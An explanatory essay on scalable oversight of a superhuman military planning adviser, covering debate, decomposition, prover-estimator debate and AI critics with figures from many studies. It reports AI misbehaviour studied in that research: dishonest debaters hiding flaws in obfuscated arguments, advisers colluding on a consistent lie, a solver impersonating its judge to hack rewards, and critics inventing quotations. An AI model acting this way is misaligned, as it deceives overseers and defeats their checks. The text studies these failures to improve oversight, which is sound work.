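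The most useful finding for a commander may be that, of the 242 judges who explained their choice, those who concentrated on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, against 46% for the rest. Better judges may simply prefer physical evidence, so telling people to look for it might help less than the gap suggests. Still, like Khan's quotations and the lorries at the river, the result suggests that people judge debates well when the argument leads to something they can check.

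### Debating a war

Some arguments about a military plan can be settled by facts a commander can check, such as how much fuel a brigade has, what load a bridge will bear, or whether a unit has reached its assembly area. Debate could be valuable in these cases even with a superhuman adviser, because the opposing adviser finds the one fact out of thousands that matters.

But suppose the second adviser objects that the enemy will move guns onto the high ground before dawn, and the first says it won't. No text they could quote or person they could call would settle the dispute. The advisers can cite the enemy's past behaviour or an intercepted message, but the commander still has to judge what the enemy will do next, which was the hard part to begin with. Irving and colleagues note that debating how a coin landed is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin, and in war the disputed event often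 hasn't happened yet.

Chance causes another difficulty, which Irving and colleagues left unsolved. Their method for checking a long simulation works only if each step has a single correct outcome. If the steps involve luck, a dishonest adviser can choose a series of events that are each plausible but very unlikely to all happen. A plan that needs ten independent events to go well, each with an 80% chance, succeeds about 11% of the time, yet an opponent who attacks any one step will look pedantic. Making each adviser state a probability for the whole plan would help, but the judge would then need a way to tell whose probability was better.

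Officers also have strong professional convictions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had 68 people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 judge factual claims about it. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, and both groups improved by about seven points. Consultancy lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. When a consultant argued for the wrong answer to a judge who had been right, the judge switched to that answer about half the time.

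That is encouraging for debate, but it worked less well on judges who were confident in a wrong answer. Of the judges who began wrong with low confidence, 62% ended with the right answer after a debate, compared with only 33% of those who began wrong with high confidence. The commander at the river, who has spent twenty-five years learning not to cross under high ground, resembles the confident group. If the adviser's plan is right, two-thirds of such commanders might hear a sound defence of it and still reject it.

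Debate also needs advisers that are real opponents. Irving and colleagues require a zero-sum game because two AIs that can both win might agree on a consistent lie. A defence ministry could accidentally create that problem, for example by rewarding both advisers whenever the commander approves a plan quickly. Even without collusion, it is hard to choose a good opponent. Two copies of one model are equally strong, which the theory requires, but they probably share blind spots. If one misses that an infrared weapon can't see through cloud, the other may miss it too. A different, weaker model might catch that error but fail to refute the stronger model's better lies.

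Joshua Engels and colleagues compared four oversight games in 2025. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), debate had the highest success rate of the four for a given gap in skill, but every game's rate fell as the overseen system grew stronger.

A debater can also do harm while winning honestly. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) analyses a formal debate in which one side must report a long series of probabilities. It shows that this side can shade each report by too little to lose, while the transcript conveys more and more about a separate question that nobody asked. The result is mathematical and involves no human judges, but a military version is easy to imagine. An adviser could win the argument about the trackway with true statements, chosen so that the armoured reserve also looked unnecessary. The commander would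 pick the right crossing but might then send the reserve away for no good reason. In the terms used earlier, debate would have improved the commander's judgment of the crossing while weakening the commander's steering of the operation.

### Trained officers and panels

None of these judges was an officer, and armies could surely do better than strangers recruited online, because officers know the subject and can practise. Irving and colleagues suggested training judges, giving more weight to the better ones and taking a majority vote. Liu and colleagues suggest checklists that make a judge assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments before deciding. An army could also hold debates about plans in exercises, run the plans in simulation, and show officers how often they backed the wrong side, which would be hard to do in most fields. This would be a start, although officers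 would learn which plans work in the simulation, and those may not work in a real war.

Khan's 88% result gives this reply some support. The team trained thirty judges and kept the 21 who gave good explanations and tended to agree with one another. But these judges also had verified quotations, so we can't tell how much the training contributed. Selecting judges for agreement is also risky in a headquarters, because it could exclude the only officer who understands why an unusual plan is right.

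Carro and colleagues' most hopeful results came from panels of three judges, but these results are easy to overstate. When votes were weighted by the judges' confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. The researchers assembled the 72 panels afterwards from people who had judged the same debate separately. Weighted voting got 47 of the 72 right and simple majority voting got 45, so the evidence for weighting is a difference of only two panels.

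A panel would need many judges to reach the accuracy a commander needs. Across the three experiments that the panels were drawn from, individual judges were right about 59% of the time after a debate. If such judges made their mistakes independently, a majority of three would be right about 63% of the time, close to what simple voting achieved, and a panel would need about ninety judges for its majority to be right 95% of the time.

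Their mistakes may not be independent, in which case even ninety would not be enough. In half of Carro's panels, most members started with a true belief about the general topic, and under weighted voting these panels were right 86% of the time after the debate. In the other half, most members started with a false belief. Debate raised those panels' accuracy from 19% to 44%, but they were still wrong more often than right. When most judges lean the wrong way, adding more who lean the same way makes the majority more likely to be wrong. Officers who attended the same staff college may well lean the same way about a plan that breaks the rules they were taught there, which is when the commander most needs a second opinion.

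A staff meeting might not fix this. In another of Carro's conditions, groups of two to four people read the debate and then discussed it for up to ten minutes. Their accuracy was 63.0% before discussion and 62.2% after. If a headquarters uses a panel, it should probably have each officer write down a verdict and a confidence level before anyone speaks. It should also include people likely to disagree, such as an engineer, an airman and an officer from an allied army. Carro and colleagues didn't test that with humans. Among their AI judges, though, discussion significantly improved accuracy only in panels of seven with different models and personas, where it rose from 58.3% to 64.3%.

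## Decomposition: splitting a plan into parts a human can check

People judge debates best when the argument reduces to something they can check. Decomposition tries to split a whole plan into parts that people can check one at a time. Engineers can also use decomposition in training, by teaching an AI to reproduce answers that people assembled from such parts.

### Training on answers built from parts

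*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed a training method called iterated amplification. In one example, a person must compare two designs for a city's transit system, which is too much to judge well alone. The person asks copies of an AI smaller questions, such as which design costs less and which passengers each would serve badly, and combines the answers into a verdict. The AI then learns to give that verdict directly.

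The AI starts by answering at random, so at first the person does all the work and the AI learns only the simplest answers. The person can then use those to answer slightly harder questions, which the AI learns to answer too. A second model imitates how the person chooses questions and combines answers, and it produces most of the training examples. If all goes well, the finished AI answers roughly as an enormous team of copies of that person would.

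Christiano and colleagues tested decomposition on five toy problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network of 64 points. The AI learned them almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. But a hand-written program took the person's place, and the researchers say the results provide no evidence about whether humans can split up real tasks. Accuracy also fell slightly with each extra layer of questions, because getting an answer right at one layer requires several right answers from the layer below.

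Training discards the smaller answers, and the finished AI may reach its conclusions in a completely different way. An adviser trained like this could recommend the widest crossing without giving the commander any smaller answers to check, so someone would have to split the plan up again.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes recursive reward modelling, in which people grade an AI's answers instead of writing their own. One AI learns a narrow task from human ratings, then helps people rate a second AI on a broader task, and so on. To grade a novel, for example, a person might rely on helpers that summarise the plot and check the grammar. An officer grading a plan might have one helper work out its fuel use and another list the buildings within range of the guns. The method assumes that grading a plan is easier than writing one.

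Decomposition also needs a complete list of things to grade, because the AI may push anything left off the list in a direction nobody wants. If no helper reports on a town across the river, officers may unknowingly reward plans that put the town under fire, and the commander will end up with an AI that makes such plans. Leike and colleagues suggest having one AI propose the list and another look for omissions. They leave open whether the helpers' mistakes grow or shrink from one AI to the next.

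### What a staff already does

A military staff divides a plan in much the same way. Intelligence officers estimate what the enemy will do, logisticians work out fuel and transport, fires officers plan the artillery and air strikes, and legal advisers check the targets. Christiano and colleagues take the success of human organisations as evidence that amplification could work, and add that copies of an AI have no office politics. But copies of one model will probably miss the same problems, whereas officers come from different careers and argue with one another.

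Staff specialists who can't say which plan is best can often say that one won't work. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, use such rejections to estimate how often an AI is right when nobody knows the right answers. Suppose an adviser picks from *K* options, of which one is correct, and for each question a specialist rules out one of the wrong options at random. If the adviser avoids the ruled-out option in a share *s* of the questions, its estimated accuracy is

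(*K* − 1)*s* − (*K* − 2).

With four courses of action, an adviser that avoids the rejected one 95% of the time picks the right one about 85% of the time. An army could use this in exercises to estimate *p*, the share of an adviser's plans that are good, which is otherwise a guess. The estimate is only valid if every wrong option is equally likely to be ruled out, but logisticians would mostly reject plans with supply problems. If the adviser's bad plans usually failed because the enemy anticipated them, the logisticians would seldom reject them and the estimate would be too high.

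### The river crossing in parts

A real crossing plan would contain hundreds of claims. These eight show how differently they behave:

| Claim | Who can judge it |
|---|---|
| The division has enough bridge sections to span the river | An engineer, by measuring and counting |
| The tanks have enough fuel to reach the site and fight for a day | A logistician, from fuel reports and range tables |
| The column can reach the bank by 03:00 | A movement planner, from distances and speeds |
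| No artillery target lies inside the town | A legal adviser, from the target list and a map |
| The enemy needs three hours to bring up guns after seeing the bridge | The adviser can estimate this better than the staff |
| Smoke will hide the bridge from the high ground until dawn | The adviser can estimate this better than the staff |
| The enemy does not expect a crossing at the widest site | Nobody, without looking at the whole plan |
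| Sending the reserve away helps the crossing more than it weakens it | Nobody, without looking at the whole plan |

Humans can settle the first four, and these are worth checking because the plan could fail if any one of them is wrong. A check of this kind would catch the infrared weapon that a planning tool might choose on a cloudy day. Splitting the claim about the guns helps much less. An officer can check how many guns the enemy has and how fast lorries can tow them, but still has to guess whether the enemy commander will order them forward.

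Parts that are each correct can also fail when combined. The bridging column and the ammunition lorries may both have accurate timetables that put them on the same narrow road at 02:00. A human can spot that clash easily, but only by comparing the two timetables, and a plan with 200 claims has 19,900 pairs to compare. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) warns that smaller tasks can lose the context of the larger one, and treats it as an open question which tasks can be usefully split.

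Each specialist could improve one part of the division's plan and still make the whole plan worse. Surprise is especially easy to lose this way. For example, engineers who send spare bridging to the widest site make the crossing safer but also easier for the enemy to predict.

### Two hundred checks

Suppose the plan rests on 200 claims, all of which must be true, and people can check each with 99% reliability. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that they check every claim correctly is

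0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13.

To raise that to 90%, they could make only about one mistake in every 1,900 checks.

Most of the damage comes from false alarms. A sound plan would attract two mistaken objections on average, and a commander who rejected every plan with an objection would reject 87% of the sound ones. When 97% of plans are sound, that is far worse than approving all of them.

An objection to a single claim is easy to recheck. If a second officer rechecks each disputed claim, independently and just as reliably, about 98% of sound plans will pass and about 98% of plans with one false claim will fail. Out of 1,000 plans, of which 970 are good, the staff would stop nearly all of the 30 bad ones and reject about 19 good ones. The commander would be right 98% of the time, compared with 97% if he approved everything, and would avoid almost all the disasters. A general verdict on the whole plan would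 probably give a worse result.

But this depends on people being able to check claims that accurately. They may manage 99% when counting bridge sections, but volunteers in Carro and colleagues' study were right only 57.6% of the time after a debate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found that people reviewing an AI agent's steps missed small errors with large effects. A new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. Time is also short. In forty minutes, one person could spend 12 seconds on each of the 200 claims, and five officers sharing the work could spend a minute on each.

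The arithmetic also assumes independence. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that sound pieces of evidence can add up to a wrong conclusion when their uncertainties are correlated. The paper is about safety research done by AI, but intelligence reports have the same problem. Suppose ten reports suggest that the far bank is undefended, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. If they are independent, the chance that all ten mislead is about one in ten million. If all ten come from one drone's camera, the chance could still be 20%. An officer who checks the reports one at a time will find nothing wrong with any of them. Bowkis and colleagues say that existing oversight protocols, including debate and recursive reward modelling, have no good solution to this.

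### Arguments nobody can break

A dishonest AI could also split the plan so that nobody can find the false part. Barnes and Christiano describe this "obfuscated arguments" problem in *Debate update*, having discovered it when they had people debate physics questions before human judges. The dishonest debater could often make an argument whose fatal error was very hard to find, even when both debaters knew the conclusion was wrong.

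For example, take a huge number that is the product of two primes. A quick test proves that the number isn't prime, but no known method finds its factors in a reasonable time. A liar who says it is prime can divide the possible factors into ranges and claim that each range contains no factors. The honest opponent knows that at least one of these claims is false, but can't tell which.

Barnes and Christiano also describe a method the liar can use on ordinary questions. The liar picks a supporting claim that would probably be true if the liar's answer were right, but would have only about an even chance of being true if the answer were wrong. The liar argues for the claim, then treats it as established and picks another. After enough rounds, the liar is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to prove almost anything.

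At the river, the second adviser might know from thousands of simulated crossings that the plan will fail, but not know which of its 200 claims is wrong. If only one is, a commander who checks ten at random has a 5% chance of finding it. The commander can't reject every such plan, because an honest case for a good plan may be just as long, and a dishonest opponent can always insist that there is a mistake somewhere. In Barnes and Christiano's honest examples, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a small claim to side with the honest debater.

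They conclude that people can trust a long argument only if a random search would expose its flaws, either because the argument is not too long or because it would take many errors to overturn it. They believe many important decisions have no such argument to support them. An expert may be rightly confident from long experience yet unable to write out a case that a layperson could check, and a superhuman adviser could be in the same position with its commander.

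### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem with a form of debate in which the opponent doesn't have to find the flaw. One AI, the prover, gives an answer and splits the case for it into a few claims. The other, the estimator, gives a probability that each claim is true. The prover picks a claim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. It then splits that claim, and the process repeats until a human judges one small claim directly. If the prover is right about the direction of the estimator's error, it gains an amount that grows with the size of the error, and the estimator loses the same amount.

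Suppose one of six claims is false and neither AI can identify it. The estimator can give each claim a five-in-six chance of being true while giving no chance that all six are true. The prover will usually pick a true claim, where the estimator is off by only a sixth. If the prover hides the flaw among six more claims in the next round, the error shrinks to about one thirty-sixth. The prover therefore gains very little by hiding a flaw that it can't find.

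Under the guarantee, an honest prover earns at least a fixed minimum, whatever the estimator does, if it can answer every claim it raises and its argument is "stable". For any lying prover, there is an estimator with comparable computing power that keeps the average reward for lying close to zero. Training should therefore favour honesty. But the guarantee covers the average over many questions, so it can't certify the plan for a particular river. The estimator's work also grows exponentially with the number of claims in each split, so the AIs would have to divide a 200-claim plan over several rounds.

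An argument is stable if small doubts about its parts create only a small doubt about its conclusion. More exactly, whenever each claim has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong, the conclusion must satisfy

P(conclusion is wrong) ≤ *ρε*,

where a small *ρ* means a robust argument. This is the definition in the July 2026 version of the paper, which corrects an error in the original theorem. Suppose that a drug counts as effective if most studies support it, and two-thirds do. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn that majority, so *ρ* is 4. If a plan needs all of its 200 claims to be true, *ρ* is 200. One false claim in an unknown place gives each claim only a 0.5% chance of being wrong, but the plan is certain to fail.

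The protocol rejects unstable arguments whether they are right or wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore say the protocol needs arguments to be stable for it to be useful, but not for it to be safe. A commander may disagree, since rejecting a sound plan can also get soldiers killed.

### Are battle plans stable enough?

Most of the river crossing works only if several things all go right. The bridge has to arrive, reach the far bank and stay up, and the enemy's guns have to arrive late. A single wrong estimate can ruin the plan, so the plan badly fails the stability condition.

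A better protocol probably won't fix this. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of problems, with a guarantee that holds for each question and not just on average. The prover loses if the opponent shows that the argument is too sensitive to small errors. Otherwise, the opponent challenges a claim picked at random, with odds set by the argument's structure. If the prover falsely says that two-thirds of the evidence supports a conclusion that needs a majority, each pick has at least a 25% chance of hitting a false claim, and 16 picks catch the lie about 99% of the time. But if the prover says that 50 out of 99 pieces of evidence support it, one error would reverse the result, and the opponent has to check all 50.

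Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it uses human judgment only for verdicts. For a chain of 200 claims, that means roughly 200 checks. If exactly one claim is false, checking 16 at random would catch it only 8% of the time.

Planners usually protect a fragile plan with backups, such as a second bridging company, but these don't improve stability. If ten things must go right and each has a backup, *ρ* is still ten, because the definition allows a backup to fail together with the thing it replaces. Backups make the plan more likely to work, but they don't make the case for it easier to verify. Having fewer things that must go right would do both, which is another reason for soldiers to prefer simple plans.

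The adviser could instead argue from results, saying that the division got across in two-thirds of 900 simulated battles and letting officers inspect 16 of them. Every battle relies on the same simulator, so this argument is less stable than it looks. If the simulator underestimates how fast the enemy can move guns, all 900 results are suspect, and inspecting more of them won't reveal the error.

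Stable arguments are easier to find for some parts of a plan. Drones, radio intercepts and patrols might each give independent evidence of where the enemy's guns are, so that no single mistake determines the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest handling exact and uncertain claims separately, with machine-checked proofs for mathematics and debate for the rest. A staff could similarly use ordinary software for fuel and timetables and debate for disputed intelligence, but the reasoning that joins these parts into a plan would remain as fragile as before.

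### How many judgments a debate needs

On paper, debate can be remarkably cheap for the judge. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, define "debate query complexity" as the smallest number of bits that a judge must read, from the question and the debate together, to be sure of deciding correctly. A bit is one yes-or-no answer. In their cheapest method, one AI writes out every step of a calculation and the other points to a step that is wrong. The judge reads which step it is and checks that step alone. For a calculation with *S* elementary logical steps, this takes at most

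log₂ *S* + 3

bits. A million steps need about 23 bits, and combining 200 claims that must all be true needs about 11. The same paper proves that every problem debate can decide efficiently needs only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length.

These figures measure only how much the judge reads, and some bits are harder to judge than others. Checking whether the lorries have arrived takes a phone call, but even an experienced general could be wrong about whether the enemy will counterattack before dawn. The theorems also assume all-powerful debaters, so the opponent always finds the false step. If an opposing AI can find the one false claim among 200, the commander has to check only that claim; otherwise, the staff may have to check nearly all of them.

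## AI critics that look for flaws in the adviser's plan

In critique, a separate AI, the critic, searches the plan for false claims. The critic doesn't have to defend a rival plan, and nobody has to split the plan into parts first. For the river crossing, the critic might report that the plan assigns the same twelve ammunition lorries to both the crossing and the armoured reserve. A staff officer could take hours to notice that, but would need only a minute to confirm it from the two transport tables.

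One confirmed flaw can be enough to reject a plan or send it back for repair, even if the commander understands little of the rest. Accepting a plan is harder, because a critic that reports no flaws may have missed some.

### The first critics

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained language models at OpenAI to criticise short summaries of stories and articles. People who saw eight AI-written criticisms of a summary found about 50% more flaws than people who worked alone. When the writer of a summary had planted a flaw to mislead readers, people with AI help found it 45% of the time, compared with 27% for people without it.

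Larger models wrote more helpful criticism, but their own summaries were also harder to criticise. The criticism improved faster in these tests, though Saunders and colleagues had no strong reason to expect that to continue. Their measurements also suggested that a model can recognise a bad answer without being able to explain what is wrong with it. Such a critic might rate the river plan as doubtful without giving the commander anything specific to check.

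McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) tested AI critics on computer code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. They paid programmers to plant subtle bugs in AI-written programs and used these to train a critic called CriticGPT. It caught substantially more of the planted bugs than experienced contractors who spent about fifty minutes on each review, but it also reported more nonexistent bugs and trivial problems than they did. Longer lists of complaints were more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include a false one.

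Contractors who edited CriticGPT's list of bugs, deleting some and adding others, were about as thorough as the critic alone and invented fewer bugs. A military staff could do the same by having an officer edit the critic's list before the commander sees it. But the programs were short, and McAleese and colleagues didn't test bugs spread across many lines. The worst flaws in a battle plan may be spread across it in the same way, as when several sensible precautions together give away the crossing site.

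### What one critique adds

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, from May 2026, tested how much of debate's benefit comes from the first objection. A strong model answered 976 programming problems or about 120 logic puzzles, and a weaker model judged whether each answer was right. The judge saw either the answer alone, the answer with a defence by the model that wrote it, the answer with one critique, or a full debate. The critic could agree with the answer.

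Debate clearly beat the one-sided defence in three of the five pairs of models. In those three, a single critique did about as well as the full debate, and the judge reached the same verdict with either method in 94% to 99% of cases. Using a single critique would save useful time for a commander who has only forty minutes.

Most of the judges' mistakes were endorsements of wrong answers, which made up at least 70% of the errors in 14 of the 20 combinations of models and format. Critique mainly reduced this kind of mistake. One judge, a mid-sized Qwen model from Alibaba, endorsed a wrong answer in 17.0% of programming cases when it saw the answer alone, and in 7.9% after one critique. It also rejected right answers less often after the critique, in 3.4% of cases, down from 4.7%.

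That judge passes the test for restored control. With a critique, it was correct 89% of the time, whereas approving every answer would have been correct about 74% of the time. But if it kept the same error rates with an adviser whose plans are good 97% of the time, it would be correct in only 94.6% of cases, and approving every plan would be better.

A Gemini judge did better on the logic puzzles. With a critique, it rejected none of the 75 right answers and about three-quarters of the wrong ones. At those rates, using the judge would beat deferring to the adviser, however good the adviser was. But 75 answers are too few to be sure that the judge never rejects right ones. A judge that wrongly rejects 3% of right answers would still accept all 75 about one time in ten, and that error rate would make using it worse than deferring to the adviser that is right 97% of the time.

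Critique didn't help in the other two pairs, where the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong. The judges also did less checking of their own when they had a critique. One judge, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, had checked the answer itself in 67% of its correct verdicts when it saw only the answer, but in just 16% when it also saw a critique. These figures come from an AI reviewer and no human verified them, but the drop is large. In one case the critic correctly warned that a program would fail if the input was zero. The judge approved the program with 99% confidence, citing a special rule for zero that the program didn't have.

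A headquarters could fall into the same habit if its officers assume the critic has done the checking. They would then be worse off than before whenever the critic missed a flaw.

### Training against a judge

Engineers can also use critics in training, where the danger is judge hacking. Zachary Kenton, who led the 2024 tests of weak judges described earlier, studied this with colleagues at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer et al., 2026). RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge's verdicts serve as the reward. The team trained a Gemini model to solve competition mathematics problems. A smaller Gemini model judged each solution eight times without an answer key, and the solver's reward was the share of verdicts in its favour. The researchers used the true answers only to monitor the training.

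When the judge saw only the solution, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. The solver had learned to add comments that impersonated the judge, and about 90% of its solutions contained them by the time training was 30% complete.

Kenton and colleagues then added a critic, which received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. The judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. The solver's peak accuracy rose only from 72.6% to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% for a solver trained on the true answers, but accuracy also stayed near its peak instead of collapsing. That matters for a military adviser because engineers have no answer key for future wars to help them decide when to stop training.

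Letting the solver reply to the critic did not help further with the ordinary judge. The team then weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than fifty words. This judge was least reliable when it saw only the solution, more reliable with a critique, and most reliable with a critique and a reply. With both, the solver became nearly as accurate as it had with the ordinary judge and a critique. A tired commander may resemble the weakened judge, in which case the adviser's reply would be worth hearing. A drawback of allowing replies was that the solver learned to write in capitals and accuse the critic.

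The critics also learned bad habits. Early in training they often confirmed correct solutions, as instructed, but later they rarely did, because the reward favoured objecting. They learned to point out real gaps, but also to quibble over whether a problem involved real or complex numbers. With the weakened judge, they made up quotations from the solution.

In early trials without a word limit, the critic wrote at great length and won almost every time. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this, but Kenton and colleagues think that judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training without a restriction like this. They also acknowledge that a critic may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle error. A flaw in a battle plan could easily take that many.

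### How fast a model learns to fool its judge

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) tested whether the pace depends more on how far the model has outgrown the judge or on the judge's own quality. Wang trained two small models on school arithmetic problems against various judges, in twelve combinations. The judges' approval rose, but the models' accuracy didn't clearly improve, and in several cases it fell badly. Under one judge, approval of the smaller model's answers to fresh problems rose from 57% to 91%, while its accuracy dropped from 33% to 25%.

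Better judges were fooled less. By late in training, the most resistant judge's rate of rejecting wrong answers had fallen by 37% and the least resistant judge's by 99%. Size was a poor predictor of resistance among judges from different developers. For three such judges of similar size, the rate fell by 37%, 67% and 85%.

The evidence on speed also suggests that how soon a model fools its judge depends more on the judge than on the gap between them. A judge with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) oversaw a model with 0.5 billion, while a 7-billion judge oversaw a 1.5-billion model. The 3-billion judge had the bigger lead over its model, so if the gap determined the speed, it should have taken at least as long to fool. But its model fooled it after about 26 training steps, compared with 90 for the 7-billion judge. A second planned comparison went the same way.

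Wang cautions that twelve combinations aren't enough to distinguish between the two explanations. Only one judge was smaller than the model it oversaw, and it solved the problems about as well as that model did. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about a judge far less capable than the adviser. Still, a defence ministry choosing an AI judge should test several under training pressure before it buys the largest.

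The wrong answers that judges accepted were mostly fluent and ordinary. In one, the model worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures but added them up to 31 instead of 41, and the strongest judge accepted it. A fuel estimate could contain the same kind of addition error, which a spreadsheet would catch.

### When a critic always finds something

A critic that objects to every plan tells the commander nothing by objecting. Let *c* be the share of bad plans to which it objects and *f* the share of good ones. By Bayes' rule, an objection multiplies the odds that the plan is bad by

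*c*/*f*.

If the critic objects to every plan, its objection doesn't change the odds that a plan is bad. A critic that objects to 99% of bad plans and 95% of good ones is hardly better. If 3% of plans are bad, its objection raises the probability that a plan is bad from 3% to 3.1%.

The critics in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* were far more selective. This table gives their objection rates, worked out from the published results, and what an objection would be worth if the same rates held for an adviser whose plans are 97% good:

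| Critic and task | Wrong answers it objected to | Right answers it objected to | Chance that a plan it objects to is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, logic | 78% | 1.3% | 65% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, logic | 49% | 2.8% | 35% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, code | 73% | 4.7% | 32% |
| gpt-oss-120B, code | 47% | 4.4% | 25% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, code | 63% | 16% | 11% |

The logic figures are rough because the Gemini critic objected to only one right answer. An objection from even the weakest critic here would more than triple the probability that a plan is bad. But for four of the five critics, most objections would be to good plans, so sending every disputed plan to human planners would do more harm than good if the planners performed as they did in DASH 3.

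False objections can be hard to dismiss. One critic traced a correct program by hand, skipped a step, and said the program gave the wrong result. When the author pointed out the missing step, the critic repeated the same faulty trace. A critic could make the same kind of error about a movement timetable, and an officer who hadn't worked through the timetable would find the objection convincing.

A critic that produces long lists needs a different calculation. Suppose false objections arise independently, with an average of *m* per plan, and a bad plan always draws one true objection as well. If the false ones follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for such counts, a list of *k* objections multiplies the odds that the plan is bad by

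*k*/*m*.

If a critic raises an average of ten false objections per plan, a list of ten objections leaves the probability that the plan is bad at 3%, and a list of twelve raises it only to 3.6%. If the critic averages one false objection in every five plans, a single objection raises that probability from 3% to 13%.

A long list of objections can still be valuable if someone can check it. But if each objection takes four minutes to check, ten would use up the commander's forty minutes. An officer who correctly dismisses each false objection 95% of the time would still uphold at least one of ten false objections for 40% of good plans. The critic stops being informative when it objects to good plans about as often as bad ones and nobody can quickly tell which objections are true.

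Vague instructions make unwarranted objections more likely. The team behind the May experiment also reviewed a popular set of 1,140 programming tasks and found faults in 646 of them. The most common fault was an instruction with more than one reasonable meaning. A critic could object truthfully that a sensible answer fails under one of those meanings. Commanders often leave orders open on purpose so that subordinates can adapt, and a determined critic will usually find some reading that the plan violates.

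An army could estimate *c* and *f* in peacetime using the method that trained CriticGPT. Officers would plant faults in sound plans from past exercises, mix the altered plans with untouched ones, and count the critic's objections to each. McAleese and colleagues note that the planted errors in their own test differ from natural ones, so the critic may do worse on the adviser's real mistakes. The officers could at least use the results to discard a critic that objects to everything.

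### Checking an answer you have already seen

Even a good critic has to overcome the commander's first impression. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied people who knew that an AI was usually but not always right. In one experiment, 192 people answered hard questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They could question an AI whose initial answers were right 75% of the time. Their own final answers were right 71% of the time, so they would have done better by accepting the AI's initial answers.

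Half of them first read AI-written arguments for both possible answers. This didn't significantly improve their overall accuracy, but they did better on the questions the AI had got wrong, which is where a critic is supposed to help. The researchers hadn't planned that comparison, so it needs repeating.

Another experiment gave 106 paid freelancers much more time. For each of 48 questions, they stated how confident they were in each option, read GPT-4's answer and explanation, and spent about twenty minutes researching online. GPT-4 was again right 75% of the time. After their research, participants were more confident in its answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants grew more confident in the conclusion whenever they found support for any claim in the explanation. An officer who confirms nine true claims in a plan could likewise grow more confident in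 it and overlook a false claim that will make the plan fail.

Half the freelancers also received a list of AI-written questions to investigate. Those freelancers were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for the others. Specialists thought that only about 40% of the questions would be useful to a non-expert. The questions included no claims that something was wrong, as a critique would, so this isn't a direct test of critics. But the result suggests that giving people things to check may not be enough.

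Ten more people did the research without seeing any AI answer. They were also right 73% of the time on average, but the best two beat all 106 others. The group is too small to prove much, but a headquarters could easily have one officer choose a crossing site before seeing the adviser's plan.

AI critics also seem to need protection from the adviser's framing. When critics in the May experiment missed an error, they had usually accepted the solver's framing of the problem and checked the answer against that. A staff could give the critic the mission and the intelligence reports, have it record its own estimate, and only then show it the plan.

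### An AI critic or a red team

Armies already use human critics called red teams, groups of officers who attack a plan from the enemy's point of view or challenge its assumptions. None of these experiments compared an AI critic with a red team, so any comparison is partly guesswork.

The critic's main advantage is speed. It could compare thousands of pairs of claims in the time a red team takes to read the plan, and it could repeat the check whenever the plan changed. Unlike a staff officer, it also doesn't risk a promotion by contradicting a general. However, training on approval could make it agree too readily, just as training to win arguments made other critics object too often.

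A red team can telephone the engineers, and it may notice something the commander cares about but never wrote down, such as the town on the far bank. The commander also knows its members and can remember which of them have raised false alarms. If the critic is a copy of the adviser, both AIs may make the same mistake, such as failing to account for cloud, and the red team is more likely to catch it.

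When the adviser is superhuman, a human red team would probably object to the widest crossing for the same reasons that already trouble the commander (the high ground and the absent reserve). If the plan is good for reasons that no officer has grasped, the red team will make the commander more confident in wrongly rejecting it. An AI critic as capable as the adviser might recognise that those objections fail and find a valid one, but the officers would have more trouble judging that objection.

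If the commander has forty minutes to decide, it may be best for the critic to produce a short list of objections and for one or two experienced officers to edit it. The commander would then hear the most serious remaining objection and the fact that would settle it. If there are several days, a full red team could work separately and compare its findings with the critic's.

### How close critique is to use

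Critique is arguably the method closest to being usable. It needs only one plan and one extra AI, and it fits a routine that staffs already follow. In the May experiment, a critique and a verdict together cost less than a dollar per problem. Critics have also helped people find flaws in real AI-written work. In one of OpenAI's checks, CriticGPT flagged problems in ChatGPT answers that a human had rated flawless, and in 24% of those cases a second person agreed that the problem substantially lowered the rating. Without a critique, a second person downgraded answers rated flawless by a similar amount only 6% of the time. The gap is partly due to the critic having picked out suspicious answers, rather than to its explanations alone, but picking them out is also useful.

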